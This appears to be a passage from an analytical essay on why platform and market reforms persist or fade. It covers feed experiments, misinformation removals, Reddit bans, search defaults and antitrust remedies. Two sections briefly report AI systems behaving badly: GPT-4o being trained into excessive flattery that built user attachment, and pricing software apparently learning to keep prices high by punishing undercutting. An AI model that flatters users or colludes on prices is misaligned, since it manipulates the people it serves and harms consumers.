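An earlier browser-extension trial by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues shows why a company might want to undo such a reform. Hiding toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube reduced their engagement and the number of adverts they saw, but it also made their own posts less toxic. A company that judges changes by engagement would probably discard this one, even though it did what its designers wanted.

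### What randomising individuals leaves out

All these trials changed the feeds of individual users while the rest of the platform stayed much the same. They can measure how a person responds to a different feed, but not how creators, other users, the algorithm or the owner would respond if everyone had that feed.

The most important effect missing from these trials may be how creators respond. Suppose a chronological feed directly reduces viewing by 10 minutes a day per user. It also rewards frequent posting, and if everyone had it, creators would post enough extra material to restore 6 of those minutes. In a trial on 10 percent of users, creators have only a tenth of the incentive, so their extra posts add about 0.6 minutes. Both groups see these posts. Treated users therefore watch 9.4 minutes less than before and the control group watches 0.6 minutes more, a difference of 10 minutes.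 Introducing the feed for everyone would reduce viewing by only 4. A larger sample would make the estimate of 10 more precise, but it would still not show how much creators' extra posts offset the change.

Reactions can also make a reform more effective than a trial suggests. If people write fewer toxic posts when they see fewer, hiding toxic posts from everyone would also reduce how many are written. A trial on individuals would mostly miss this, because one treated person has almost no effect on what their friends write. For the same reason, paying individuals to leave a network reveals little about what would happen if their friends left with them.

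The algorithm creates a subtler problem when it learns from both groups. In the sleep experiment, the gap in late-night use between treated and untreated users shrank over eight weeks. The treated users may have drifted back to their old habits, or the untreated users' feeds may have changed in the same way as the treated users' feeds. In the second case, the measured effect would have faded even though the whole platform had changed permanently. Luo and colleagues think such spillovers were limited because only a tenth of users were treated and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history, but they had no group completely outside the shared system to check this against.

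A platform's owner may also tolerate a change in a trial that it would resist if the change applied to all users. A large platform loses almost no revenue when a few thousand people watch fewer adverts for seven weeks, so the trial does not show how hard the company would work to recover a large loss.

Researchers can capture some of these reactions by randomising whole groups whose members mostly interact with one another, such as towns or language communities, but this makes the estimates less precise. If there are n people in each group and the correlation between members' outcomes is r, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. With 50 groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 5.95, so 5,000 people provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. A platform with 400 million daily users, like the one that ran the sleep campaign, could easily make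 up for this by adding more groups, but outside researchers who have to recruit and pay each participant usually can't.

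## Observed rule changes and algorithmic markets

A rule change that covers a whole platform leaves no control group, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the change, and their conclusions can depend heavily on that estimate.

### Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation

On 18 November 2020, Facebook removed one of its largest antivaccine pages. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that kept posting them, and in February 2021 it extended this policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) tracked 216 public pages and 100 public groups about vaccines from a year before the November removal until February 2022. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group.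 By the end, 65 of the 206 antivaccine pages and groups were gone, as were 15 of the 110 provaccine ones.

The researchers used a comparative interrupted time series. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures from the year before the policy, projected it forward, and measured how far the actual figures differed from the projection. They then compared the gap for antivaccine material with the gap for provaccine material, which general changes on Facebook should also have affected. Engagement is the total number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions.

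| Measure (projection = 100) | Antivaccine | Provaccine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts on pages | 49 | 72 |
| Posts in groups | 32 | 115 (not significant) |
| Engagement on pages | 73 (not significant) | 78 |
| Engagement in groups | 133 | 109 (not significant) |

The number of antivaccine posts fell steeply, but total engagement with them did not detectably fall. In groups, the remaining posts must on average have attracted about four times the engagement expected from the earlier trend.

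The result for pages is much less certain than the result for groups. The 95 percent range for pages is 28 to 190, so the policy could have cut engagement on antivaccine pages by more than two thirds without the study detecting it. The range for groups is 105 to 169, which excludes a fall below the projection. However, the rise in antivaccine groups was not significant when compared with provaccine groups, of which there were only eight.

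Some of the remaining material also got worse. On antivaccine pages, the odds that a post was about severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines rose 41 percent relative to the trend. Similar topics also became more common in antivaccine groups, but they increased more in provaccine groups, so Broniatowski and colleagues do not attribute the increase in antivaccine groups to the policy.

### The recovery in the preprints

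The claim that engagement fell and then recovered comes from earlier versions of this study. According to the first, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022), posts on antivaccine pages fell to 29 percent of their earlier level and engagement to 23 percent, and both recovered over the following six months. That would be resistance as defined at the start, because the effect shrank while the policy was still in force. But engagement on provaccine pages also fell, to 30 percent, so most of the initial drop may have had a cause that affected both kinds of page.

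A later preprint, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reported a smaller fall. It found that engagement on antivaccine pages averaged 37 percent below the projection but repeatedly returned to the predicted range. It described the links between these pages as "self-healing" because the share of posts containing them had returned to its projected level by June 2021.

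The 2023 paper gives an average over the whole period and doesn't report the sharp fall or the recovery. For pages, that average can't be distinguished from the earlier trend. A fall and a recovery would point to a loop that corrects deviations, whereas engagement that never clearly left its trend gives no sign of one. The final estimate is too imprecise to rule out either pattern.

### Architecture, demand, or the arrival of a vaccine

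Broniatowski and colleagues attribute their findings to Facebook's architecture, the designed structure through which information flows. They describe three layers. Administrators link to one another's pages, so followers of a removed page can find another. Groups and pages post the same material at nearly the same time, so copies survive when Facebook removes one. Users' reactions help determine what the ranking software shows in other people's feeds. In terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, users had more ways to respond than Facebook had blocked.

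The policy damaged these routes. The odds that an antivaccine post linked to another antivaccine page fell to 30 percent of the trend, but the remaining links still connected the network. Pages posting the same link within 33 seconds of each other, a sign of coordination, fell to 41 percent of the trend. This broke the coordinating network into pieces, and new groups then reconnected some of them.

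The evidence for the third layer is weaker. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking in September 2020. The odds of an angry reaction to antivaccine posts were later about half what was expected, and other reactions were more common. The researchers suggest that users found a way around the change. But the reactions may have shifted because posts about deaths and injuries make people sad, while posts about politics made them angry.

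A largely unchanged architecture can explain how people found antivaccine material, but not why they wanted it. The team's simulation fitted the later data best when simulated removals shifted demand to the surviving pages and groups instead of reducing it. This is consistent with stable demand for the material but does not prove it.

The vaccine rollout may also have hidden the policy's effect. The policy began just as the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived, and the projection was based on a year without them. Suppose the rollout would have doubled engagement with antivaccine posts, but the removals halved it. Engagement would have stayed on trend, and the policy would have looked ineffective. The comparison with provaccine pages accounts for this only if the rollout raised interest in both kinds of material by the same proportion.

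### Vaccine rules on Twitter, and their withdrawal

The architectural account predicts that removals will work even less well on Twitter, where any account can share posts from any other. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined over 400 million tweets. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets after Twitter began removing misinformation. But other sceptical communities grew, and the share from all of them together rose from about 25 percent before the policy to about 60 percent by the end of 2022.

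This fits the prediction, but growing opposition to vaccine mandates during 2021 could also explain it. The study compares communities within Twitter and cannot show what would have happened without the policy, so it avoids causal language. Comparing Twitter with Facebook does not isolate the effect of architecture either, because the companies also differed in their users, rules and enforcement.

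Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy on 23 November 2022, providing a rare chance to study what happens when an intervention ends. *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the weeks before and after, and found that the odds of a vaccine-related tweet being antivaccine rose by 60 percent. If 30 percent of these tweets had been antivaccine before, about 41 percent would be afterwards. The quick rise suggests that the policy had been limiting antivaccine tweets, even though sceptics had gained ground while it was in force.

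But this compared only two weeks and had no control group. The antivaccine film *Died Suddenly*, released on 21 November, could account for part of the rise and for the greater prominence of health scares. Two weeks is also too short a period to show whether the level stayed high.

### Forums that Reddit closed

Reddit consists of separate forums called subreddits, which the company can close. In June 2015 it banned r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to ridicule overweight people, and soon afterwards a large racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched contributors to the two forums with users of similar forums whose accounts were comparable in age, activity and popularity.

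After the ban, 21 percent of the r/fatpeoplehate contributors stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Among those who stayed, the gap in the use of hateful words between contributors and their matches shrank by 59 to 91 percent, depending on the forum and the list of words. People set up replacement forums, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks. Hateful language did not change significantly in the forums that received many of the displaced users.

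Part of the fall in hateful words may be automatic. If someone writes nine slurs a week in one forum and one elsewhere, closing that forum cuts their total by 90 percent even if they behave the same elsewhere. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) criticise earlier studies for not separating this automatic fall from changes in behaviour. They studied Reddit's closure of about 2,000 forums at once in June 2020, and counted only comments that users of those forums left elsewhere. Slurs in these comments fell by about 20 percent relative to comments by other users. This effect is much smaller, but it is better evidence that people changed how they wrote.

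Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no sign that users had rebuilt the closed forums elsewhere on Reddit. People from those forums replied to one another more often for about a week, and then no more than before the ban. In the main results, the heaviest users left about 5 percent more comments on the rest of the site, although the paper's introduction gives 10 percent. Reddit therefore lost little activity because of the ban and may have gained some outside the closed forums, which helps explain why the company had no commercial reason to reverse the ban.

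Their measure misses hateful remarks that contain no listed slur, so users who switched to coded language would appear to have improved. Averages can also hide users who got worse. *The Great Ban* (2024), another study of the 2020 closures, found that toxicity fell by 6.6 percent on average among affected users who stayed, but that about 5 percent of users became much more toxic. It also found that 15.6 percent of affected users left Reddit, whereas Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no difference in departures between affected and unaffected users.

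### Communities that moved elsewhere

A ban that works for Reddit could still fail for society if the banned community flourishes on another site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The study compared activity on Reddit in the 120 days before each intervention with activity on the new site in the 120 days after.

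| Change on the new site | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Daily active users | −65% | −116% |
| Daily newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Toxic share of posts about the group's targets | +42% | No significant change |

A fall can exceed 100 percent because the method measures the drop from a projected trend, which was rising for r/Incels, and divides it by the earlier average.

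Posts per user rose mainly because the most active members moved. Among members whose usernames matched on both sites, the typical r/The_Donald member posted about 43 percent less after moving, and the typical r/Incels member about 31 percent less.

The rise in toxicity on the Trump supporters' site is harmful, but posting also fell by 55 percent. Even with a 42 percent higher toxic share, that would leave about a third fewer toxic posts in total. The increase in toxicity also shrank over time. At the estimated rate it would have disappeared after about 150 days, a month beyond the end of the data, though it might equally have levelled off.

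Neither community had a control group, and the protests after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 raised activity on the Trump supporters' site near the end of the study. A smaller, angrier community might also do more harm per member, and post counts can't measure that harm.

Some groups survive a move better than others. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compares r/FatPeopleHate with GreatAwakening, a forum about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Both moved partly to Voat, a site similar to Reddit. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), the QAnon group held together better and was more likely to rebuild its old social connections, and some of its members later moved from Voat to a third site.

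Shared belief may give people a stronger reason to regroup than shared ridicule does, but two forums are too few to establish this. Voat, where they regrouped, was also far smaller than Reddit. In six large communities that existed on both sites, Reddit had between 46 and 381 times as much activity as Voat, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025).

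Reddit's bans probably lasted better than Facebook's removals partly because Reddit closed whole communities and then their replacements, while about two thirds of the antivaccine pages and groups in the Facebook study remained. Demand also differed, since no event in 2015 gave millions of people a new interest in the content of r/fatpeoplehate. The studies also measured different things. Reddit's users wrote fewer hateful words while remaining active, but the Facebook study counted likes and comments, which could have missed a similar change.

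### Users who brought back a chatbot

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend or companion. Within a day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and it was back within a week, though GPT-5 remained the default.

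In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It stated that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the retirement.

OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained, because it wanted to keep its subscribers. The reversal was deliberate, but nothing suggests that GPT-4o did anything to protect itself. The other models that OpenAI removed on the same day drew less protest, which suggests that users were attached to GPT-4o as well as annoyed by the sudden change.

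Ordinary training may have helped to create that attachment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and it attributed the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A system trained to please people can gain defenders even if nobody intends it to, as the argument from dependence predicts.

The retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 shows that such resistance can be temporary, but it is unclear why it weakened. Making another model the default may have reduced the number of attached users during the six months. OpenAI had also given two weeks' notice, released newer models with adjustable personalities, and faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had harmed vulnerable people. Any of these could have mattered, and there is no comparison case that would separate their effects.

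The 0.1 percent figure also understates attachment to GPT-4o among people who could choose it, because free users could not. If one user in 20 pays, for example, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of paying users. Some users were still attached to the model, although OpenAI could overrule them more easily than it could have in August.

### German petrol stations

Another kind of observed change occurs when firms adopt pricing software and researchers track how the market responds. In simulations, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high by punishing undercutting. Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for signs of this among German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). Germany requires stations to report every price change, and pricing software based on machine learning became widely available there around 2017.

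No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures shifted abruptly at about the same time. Many of the shifts occurred in 2017, soon after the software became available, which supports the method.

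Stations that expected higher margins for other reasons might have been more likely to buy the software. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since a decision made at headquarters should depend less on conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised margins by about 9 percent on average, but stations with no competitor in their postcode area saw no increase. This comparison is the most informative in the study because software that only estimated demand better should also have raised margins at those stations.

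In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would have risen to a little over 10. The increase began only about a year after both had adopted. That delay is consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, and is harder to explain if the software's immediate effect was to cut costs.

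However, the researchers could not see the programs. Managers might have taken a year to learn how to use the software, or the supplier might have improved it. Two stations with the same supplier might also have received similar advice without either program learning to punish the other. If the method misdated some adoptions, part of the measured delay may be an error.

The study also does not show that the high margins are hard to reverse, because nobody switched the software off. A long outage at one of two neighbouring stations would help test this. If margins fell and then rose again when the software returned, the software would be the likely cause. If they stayed high throughout, the owners might have learned to avoid price competition themselves.

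### Rents and shared data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. The court cases against RealPage concern a simpler mechanism than learned punishment, because landlords who share information through an intermediary don't need programs that learn to cooperate. RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that its customers were free to reject its recommendations.

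By the end of 2025, most of these disputes had moved towards settlement without a trial to establish whether the software had raised rents unlawfully. In October, landlords including Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims. In November, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using rivals' confidential data when recommending rents, and could train its models on that data only once it was at least 12 months old. It would also redesign features that limited rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor.

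The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared rents in buildings that used pricing software with rents in others nearby. Landlords who used the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad ones, as a landlord acting alone might do with better information. But rents were also higher where more landlords used it, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated from their model that coordination added about $25 a month per apartment.

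That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how landlords would otherwise have competed. Comparing landlords who use the software with those who don't would not isolate its effect, because landlords without it can also charge more when their neighbours do. The software may therefore have changed rents in the control group too.

If a court enforced the proposed restrictions, they would provide a better test of whether sharing current data had kept rents high. If so, rents should fall in areas where many landlords used RealPage, relative to areas where few did. If rents did not fall in this way, the software might never have raised them much, year-old data might be enough for landlords to keep coordinating, or landlords might have learned to match one another's published rents.

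### Why stock exchanges sell speed

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Their owners may preserve this arrangement even though almost everyone else would be better off without it. When news changes what a share is worth, the first trader to react can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. Arriving a millionth of a second earlier can decide who profits, so trading firms pay exchanges for faster data and for space beside the exchanges' computers.

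In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. An exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second, then execute them together at a single price. A tiny advantage in speed would rarely matter, because traders whose orders arrived in the same interval would compete on price.

Budish, Robin Lee and Shim asked why exchanges had not adopted this in *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (2019). In their model, users are not locked in, because the same shares trade on every American exchange and brokers can send each order to whichever has the best price. A new exchange therefore does not need to attract everybody at once. This competition keeps trading fees low, at roughly a hundredth of a cent per share for each side. Exchanges earn far more from selling fast access, because firms can buy fast access to an exchange only from the exchange itself.

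An exchange that introduced batch auctions would attract traders and could charge them higher fees for a while. But its rivals could copy it, competition would drive the fees back down, and nobody would need to buy speed any more. Suppose each existing exchange earns 10 a year from speed. The first to introduce auctions earns 25 a year until others copy it, and everyone earns 1 a year after that. These are the earnings over five years:

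| Choice | Rivals copy after one year | Rivals copy after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing exchange changes nothing, and nor do its rivals | 50 | 50 |
| Existing exchange introduces auctions | 29 | 53 |
| Newcomer introduces auctions after paying 35 to start | −6 | 18 |

When competitors can copy a new design quickly, neither an existing exchange nor a newcomer gains from improving the market. Budish and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might only need to encourage the change, for example by lowering the cost of starting an exchange or protecting an innovator from imitation for a limited time. In the table, one more year of protection is enough. This lock-in is unusual because users could move easily, but the move would be costly for the exchanges' owners.

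The model explains low fees and the sale of speed well, but no exchange has tested its main prediction by replacing continuous trading with batch auctions across the American market. The attempts so far have been partial. IEX, which became an exchange in 2016, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second so that it can update certain prices before fast traders exploit them. Large exchanges and trading firms opposed its application. When IEX later introduced an order type to protect traders from such exploitation, the trading firm Citadel Securities sued the regulator for approving it, and lost in 2022. IEX still operates, but it handles only a few percent of American share trading.

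Other attempts fared worse. NYSE American, a smaller exchange with the same owner as the New York Stock Exchange, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a delay only for traders accepting other traders' offers, but the proposal never took effect, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange in 2018. In 2020 the regulator rejected a similar plan from Cboe, another large exchange group. Cboe began running periodic auctions in American shares in 2022, but only on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading.

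This record fits the theory that existing exchanges protect their income from speed, but it has other explanations. A delay is a weaker reform than a batch auction, so IEX's small share does not show that traders would reject batch auctions. Regulators blocked some designs because those designs treated traders unequally. Investors may also value immediate trading more than the model assumes. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions throughout the trading day for many years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. No rival exchange traded the same shares and could copy its design, so the theory, which is about competing American exchanges, doesn't explain the switch.

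## Switching experiments and competition remedies

American share traders can switch exchanges immediately, so the exchanges' position does not depend on lock-in. With most platforms it is harder to tell why people stay. Google, for example, handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. People may use it because its results are better, because they are used to it, or because they never changed their browser's default. Data from so many searches may also help keep it ahead.

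*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop using Google's Chrome browser or Microsoft's Edge. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months. Of the 1,461 people who completed the study, about 96 percent had started as Google users. The researchers had randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

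| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share at first | Bing's share by the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and helped them set it | 2% | 2.5% |
| Changed default | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 73% | About 40% |
| Trial | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | 60% | 22% |

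### Learning, habit and inattention

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect, so the trouble of changing a setting cannot be what keeps most Google users on Google. People in the trial group answered the same question after using Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who had switched for $10 decided to keep it. In an exit survey, 66 percent of people who stayed with Bing after the trial said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

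Allcott and colleagues interpret this mainly as learning, but the second answer sounds more like habit. The few Bing users in the study help to separate the two explanations. Those who had been paid to try Google for two weeks later made 16 percent of their searches on it, compared with 18 percent among those who only had to choose a search engine. If two weeks were enough to form a habit, more of the Bing users in the trial should have stayed with Google. This supports the learning explanation, although the two groups had only 65 members in total and many Bing users were probably already familiar with Google.

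Inattention partly explains why people in the changed-default group kept using Bing. Those who accepted the money had agreed to use it for only two days, and nobody later asked them to choose a search engine. After two months, 46 percent of them were still using Bing, compared with 35 percent of those who completed the longer trial. Of the 46 percent who stayed, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or had found it too much effort, while 38 percent wanted to keep Bing.

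Google's share therefore did not return to its old level when the payments ended. In the changed-default group, its share levelled off after about four weeks. This looks like hysteresis, although two months is too short to rule out a slow return. Without an intervention, the loop favours Google, because people who never try Bing have no reason to revise their low opinion of it.

### Dividing up Google's share

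The researchers then used the results to model how people choose a search engine. They estimated that switching costs less than a cent and that 34 percent of people never reconsider their default. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after having tried it. The 21-cent difference matters because so many people are nearly indifferent. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 percent, whereas $25 raised it to only 74 percent.

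The model predicts that about 3 percent of Chrome users would choose Bing if asked today, and 18 percent if they had tried it. If Bing became Chrome's default, the 34 percent who never pay attention would keep it, as would 18 percent of the remaining 66 percent, or about 12 percent of all Chrome users. Bing's share on Chrome would then be about 46 percent.

The model's predictions for all American desktop searches are as follows:

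| Change | Google's share | Effect on the average user, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | |
| Google shares its search data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Everyone also pays attention and can switch at no cost | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome shows a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
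| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |

By this estimate, about 76 of Google's 89 points reflect a real preference for Google over Bing, and the other 13 come from mistaken beliefs and inattention. Making Bing the default everywhere would do a lot of harm because inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be left using Bing. The $73 loss assumes they would never switch back, which is a large extrapolation from two months of data.

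Comparing Google's share across browsers would overstate the effect of defaults. Google has 99 percent of searches on Chrome and 22 percent on Edge, where Bing is the default. The model predicts that Google's share on Edge would rise to only 34 percent if every Edge user made an attentive, informed choice. Most people who prefer Google have presumably installed Chrome already.

To estimate the value of data, the researchers followed new search terms in Bing's records and measured how much the results improved as more people searched for them. They estimated that Google's data would raise the click rate on Bing's top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Even a large change in quality may not cause many users to switch. When the extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, they rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance.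 The true fall could have been as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data speculative. It covers search and click records but not the much larger job of indexing the web, and the rival it considers is already big. Each doubling of the data improves results by about the same amount, so a much smaller rival would have more to gain. The model also leaves out investment. If Google is better partly because twenty years of high revenue paid for improvements, some of its 76 points result from its earlier dominance.

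### Apps that users would pay to be rid of

Other people's choices matter much more when someone picks a social network than when they pick a search engine. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Then they asked how much the student would need to be paid, or would pay, to have students at their university deactivate together.

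In a 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of about $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while others stayed. But they would have paid about $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone, including themselves, to quit. The average student would therefore lose by quitting alone but gain if everyone quit. The incumbent's users in the earlier two-platform example faced the same problem, except that the better alternative here is to have no such platform, rather than a rival one.

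The usual way to value a free service is to ask how much money people would accept to give it up, and by that measure both apps benefit their users a lot. The measure leaves out the harm an app does to people who stay off it, such as missing what their friends are talking about. A student may stay on an app to avoid that harm without liking the app.

The amounts are open to some doubt. A student who thinks a joint deactivation unlikely can use the question to express disapproval without expecting to pay. Some students may also want a four-week break from TikTok without wanting to lose it for good. And students who expect their friends to turn to Instagram when TikTok disappears would not necessarily want both apps gone. A common but weaker objection is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This could inflate the $59, but it can't explain why students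 would pay for a joint departure instead of asking for compensation.

College students are unusually close to one another and unusually heavy users, so the result may not extend to groups such as small businesses that find customers on Instagram. For students, it supports the idea that a university or school could help by getting them to leave on the same date.

### What choice screens have changed

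Regulators have tried something like the active-choice treatment on whole countries. After the European Commission fined Google in 2018 over its contracts with makers of Android phones, Google introduced choice screens in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). Russia had obtained a choice screen in 2017. In Turkey, the competition authority stopped Google from requiring phone makers to install its search engine as the default.

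*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that these measures reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than 10 in Russia and Turkey. An earlier version, summarised on VoxEU, put the reductions at under 2 points in the EEA, 7 in Russia and 12 in Turkey. The sizes depend on the method, but the effect was much smaller in Europe in both versions.

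Poor design might explain Europe's result. Decarolis and colleagues report that from April 2019, Google showed people lists of five search apps and five browsers when they opened its app store after an update. In 2020 it added a screen for new phones and made rival search engines bid for places on it. The auction favoured companies that earned the most from each user, which were not necessarily the ones that users liked best. Google dropped the auction in 2021.

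Yet Allcott and colleagues predict that even if every Chrome user in the United States saw a choice screen and paid attention to it, the fall would be only 1.3 points. A better design might therefore have achieved little more in Europe. Russia differed because many Russians already used the search engine Yandex on their computers and could judge it when the choice appeared, whereas most Europeans knew little about the alternatives.

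Microsoft's browser choice screen, an older remedy, is harder to judge because the company, through evasion or at least neglect, did not fully carry it out. Microsoft agreed in 2009 to show European users of Windows a choice of browsers, and did so from March 2010 until the end of 2014. But for 14 months in 2011 and 2012, the screen failed to appear on more than 15 million computers. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the Commission fined it €561 million. Internet Explorer was already losing users before 2010, and it also lost them in the United States, which had no such screen. Competition from better browsers probably contributed more to its decline than the screen did, and mattered more than the screen's absence.

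### The Digital Markets Act

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed duties on the largest platforms, including offering browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. The European Commission began investigating Apple's choice screen almost immediately and closed the case in April 2025, after Apple had redesigned the screen.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in 2025 that its daily users in Germany and France had roughly doubled on iPhones but risen by only about a tenth on Android phones. Apple showed its browser choice screen to people when they opened Apple's own browser, while Google showed its choice screen mainly to people setting up a new phone, so part of the difference is probably due to how many people saw a choice. But Mozilla has an interest in the result, and even a doubling can be a small gain in market share, such as from 1 percent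 to 2 percent.

The Act also requires WhatsApp to let its users exchange messages with users of other services that ask to connect. In the two-platform example, full interoperability removed the need for users to move together. But WhatsApp's first connections, which its owner Meta announced in November 2025, were with two little-known newcomers, BirdyChat and Haiket. WhatsApp users also have to turn the feature on. Signal and Threema, which are better established, declined to connect because they feared for their users' privacy.

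If WhatsApp keeps its share, it may be because the people its users want to reach are still on WhatsApp. A fairer test of interoperability would need a rival that already had many users in one country and was willing to connect to WhatsApp.

Apple has had to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, but it attached new fees and conditions. Setapp, one of the first such stores, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing terms. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In both cases Apple was deliberately defending its position, so they provide little evidence of whether iPhone owners would use a rival store on equal terms.

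### The American search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default. Google spends about $26 billion a year on such deals, mostly with phone and browser makers. In September 2025 he refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell Chrome, citing growing competition from companies such as OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*.

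His final order, issued in December 2025, bans exclusive deals, limits default deals to one year, and requires Google to supply qualifying rivals with search results and some of its search data. Google may still pay to be the default.

Very few of these measures have had time to work. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reports that Mehta complained on 30 October 2026 about delays in preparing them. Google is appealing against the whole ruling. The government wants the appeals court to overturn Google's permission to keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google will otherwise be able to use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults (brief quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*,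 2026). In October both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

Google's share in late 2026 therefore doesn't show whether the remedy works. But if Allcott and colleagues are right, the judge ordered the measure with the least effect, data sharing, and left alone the defaults, which matter much more. The order also leaves out a trial period followed by a choice, which did best in the model. If payments were banned, Apple might keep Google as the default without being paid, because its customers prefer it. A ban could also hurt Mozilla, which depends on Google's money to develop Firefox, one of the few independent browsers.

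### The advertising-technology case

Google also runs much of the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. A site uses a publisher ad server to decide which advert to show, and an ad exchange to auction the space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegal monopolies in both markets and had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX.

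The government wanted Google to sell AdX. Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026, finding that such remedies were "neither realistic nor needed". National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she required a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before she would order a sale, and did not find one. She ordered changes in conduct instead:

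- Google must let websites use DFP without AdX, and AdX must bid on the same terms through rival ad servers.
- Google must connect AdX to Prebid, free software with which a website can ask several exchanges for bids at once.
- Websites may set different minimum prices for different exchanges, which Google's "unified pricing rules" had prevented.
- Websites may take their data with them to another ad server.
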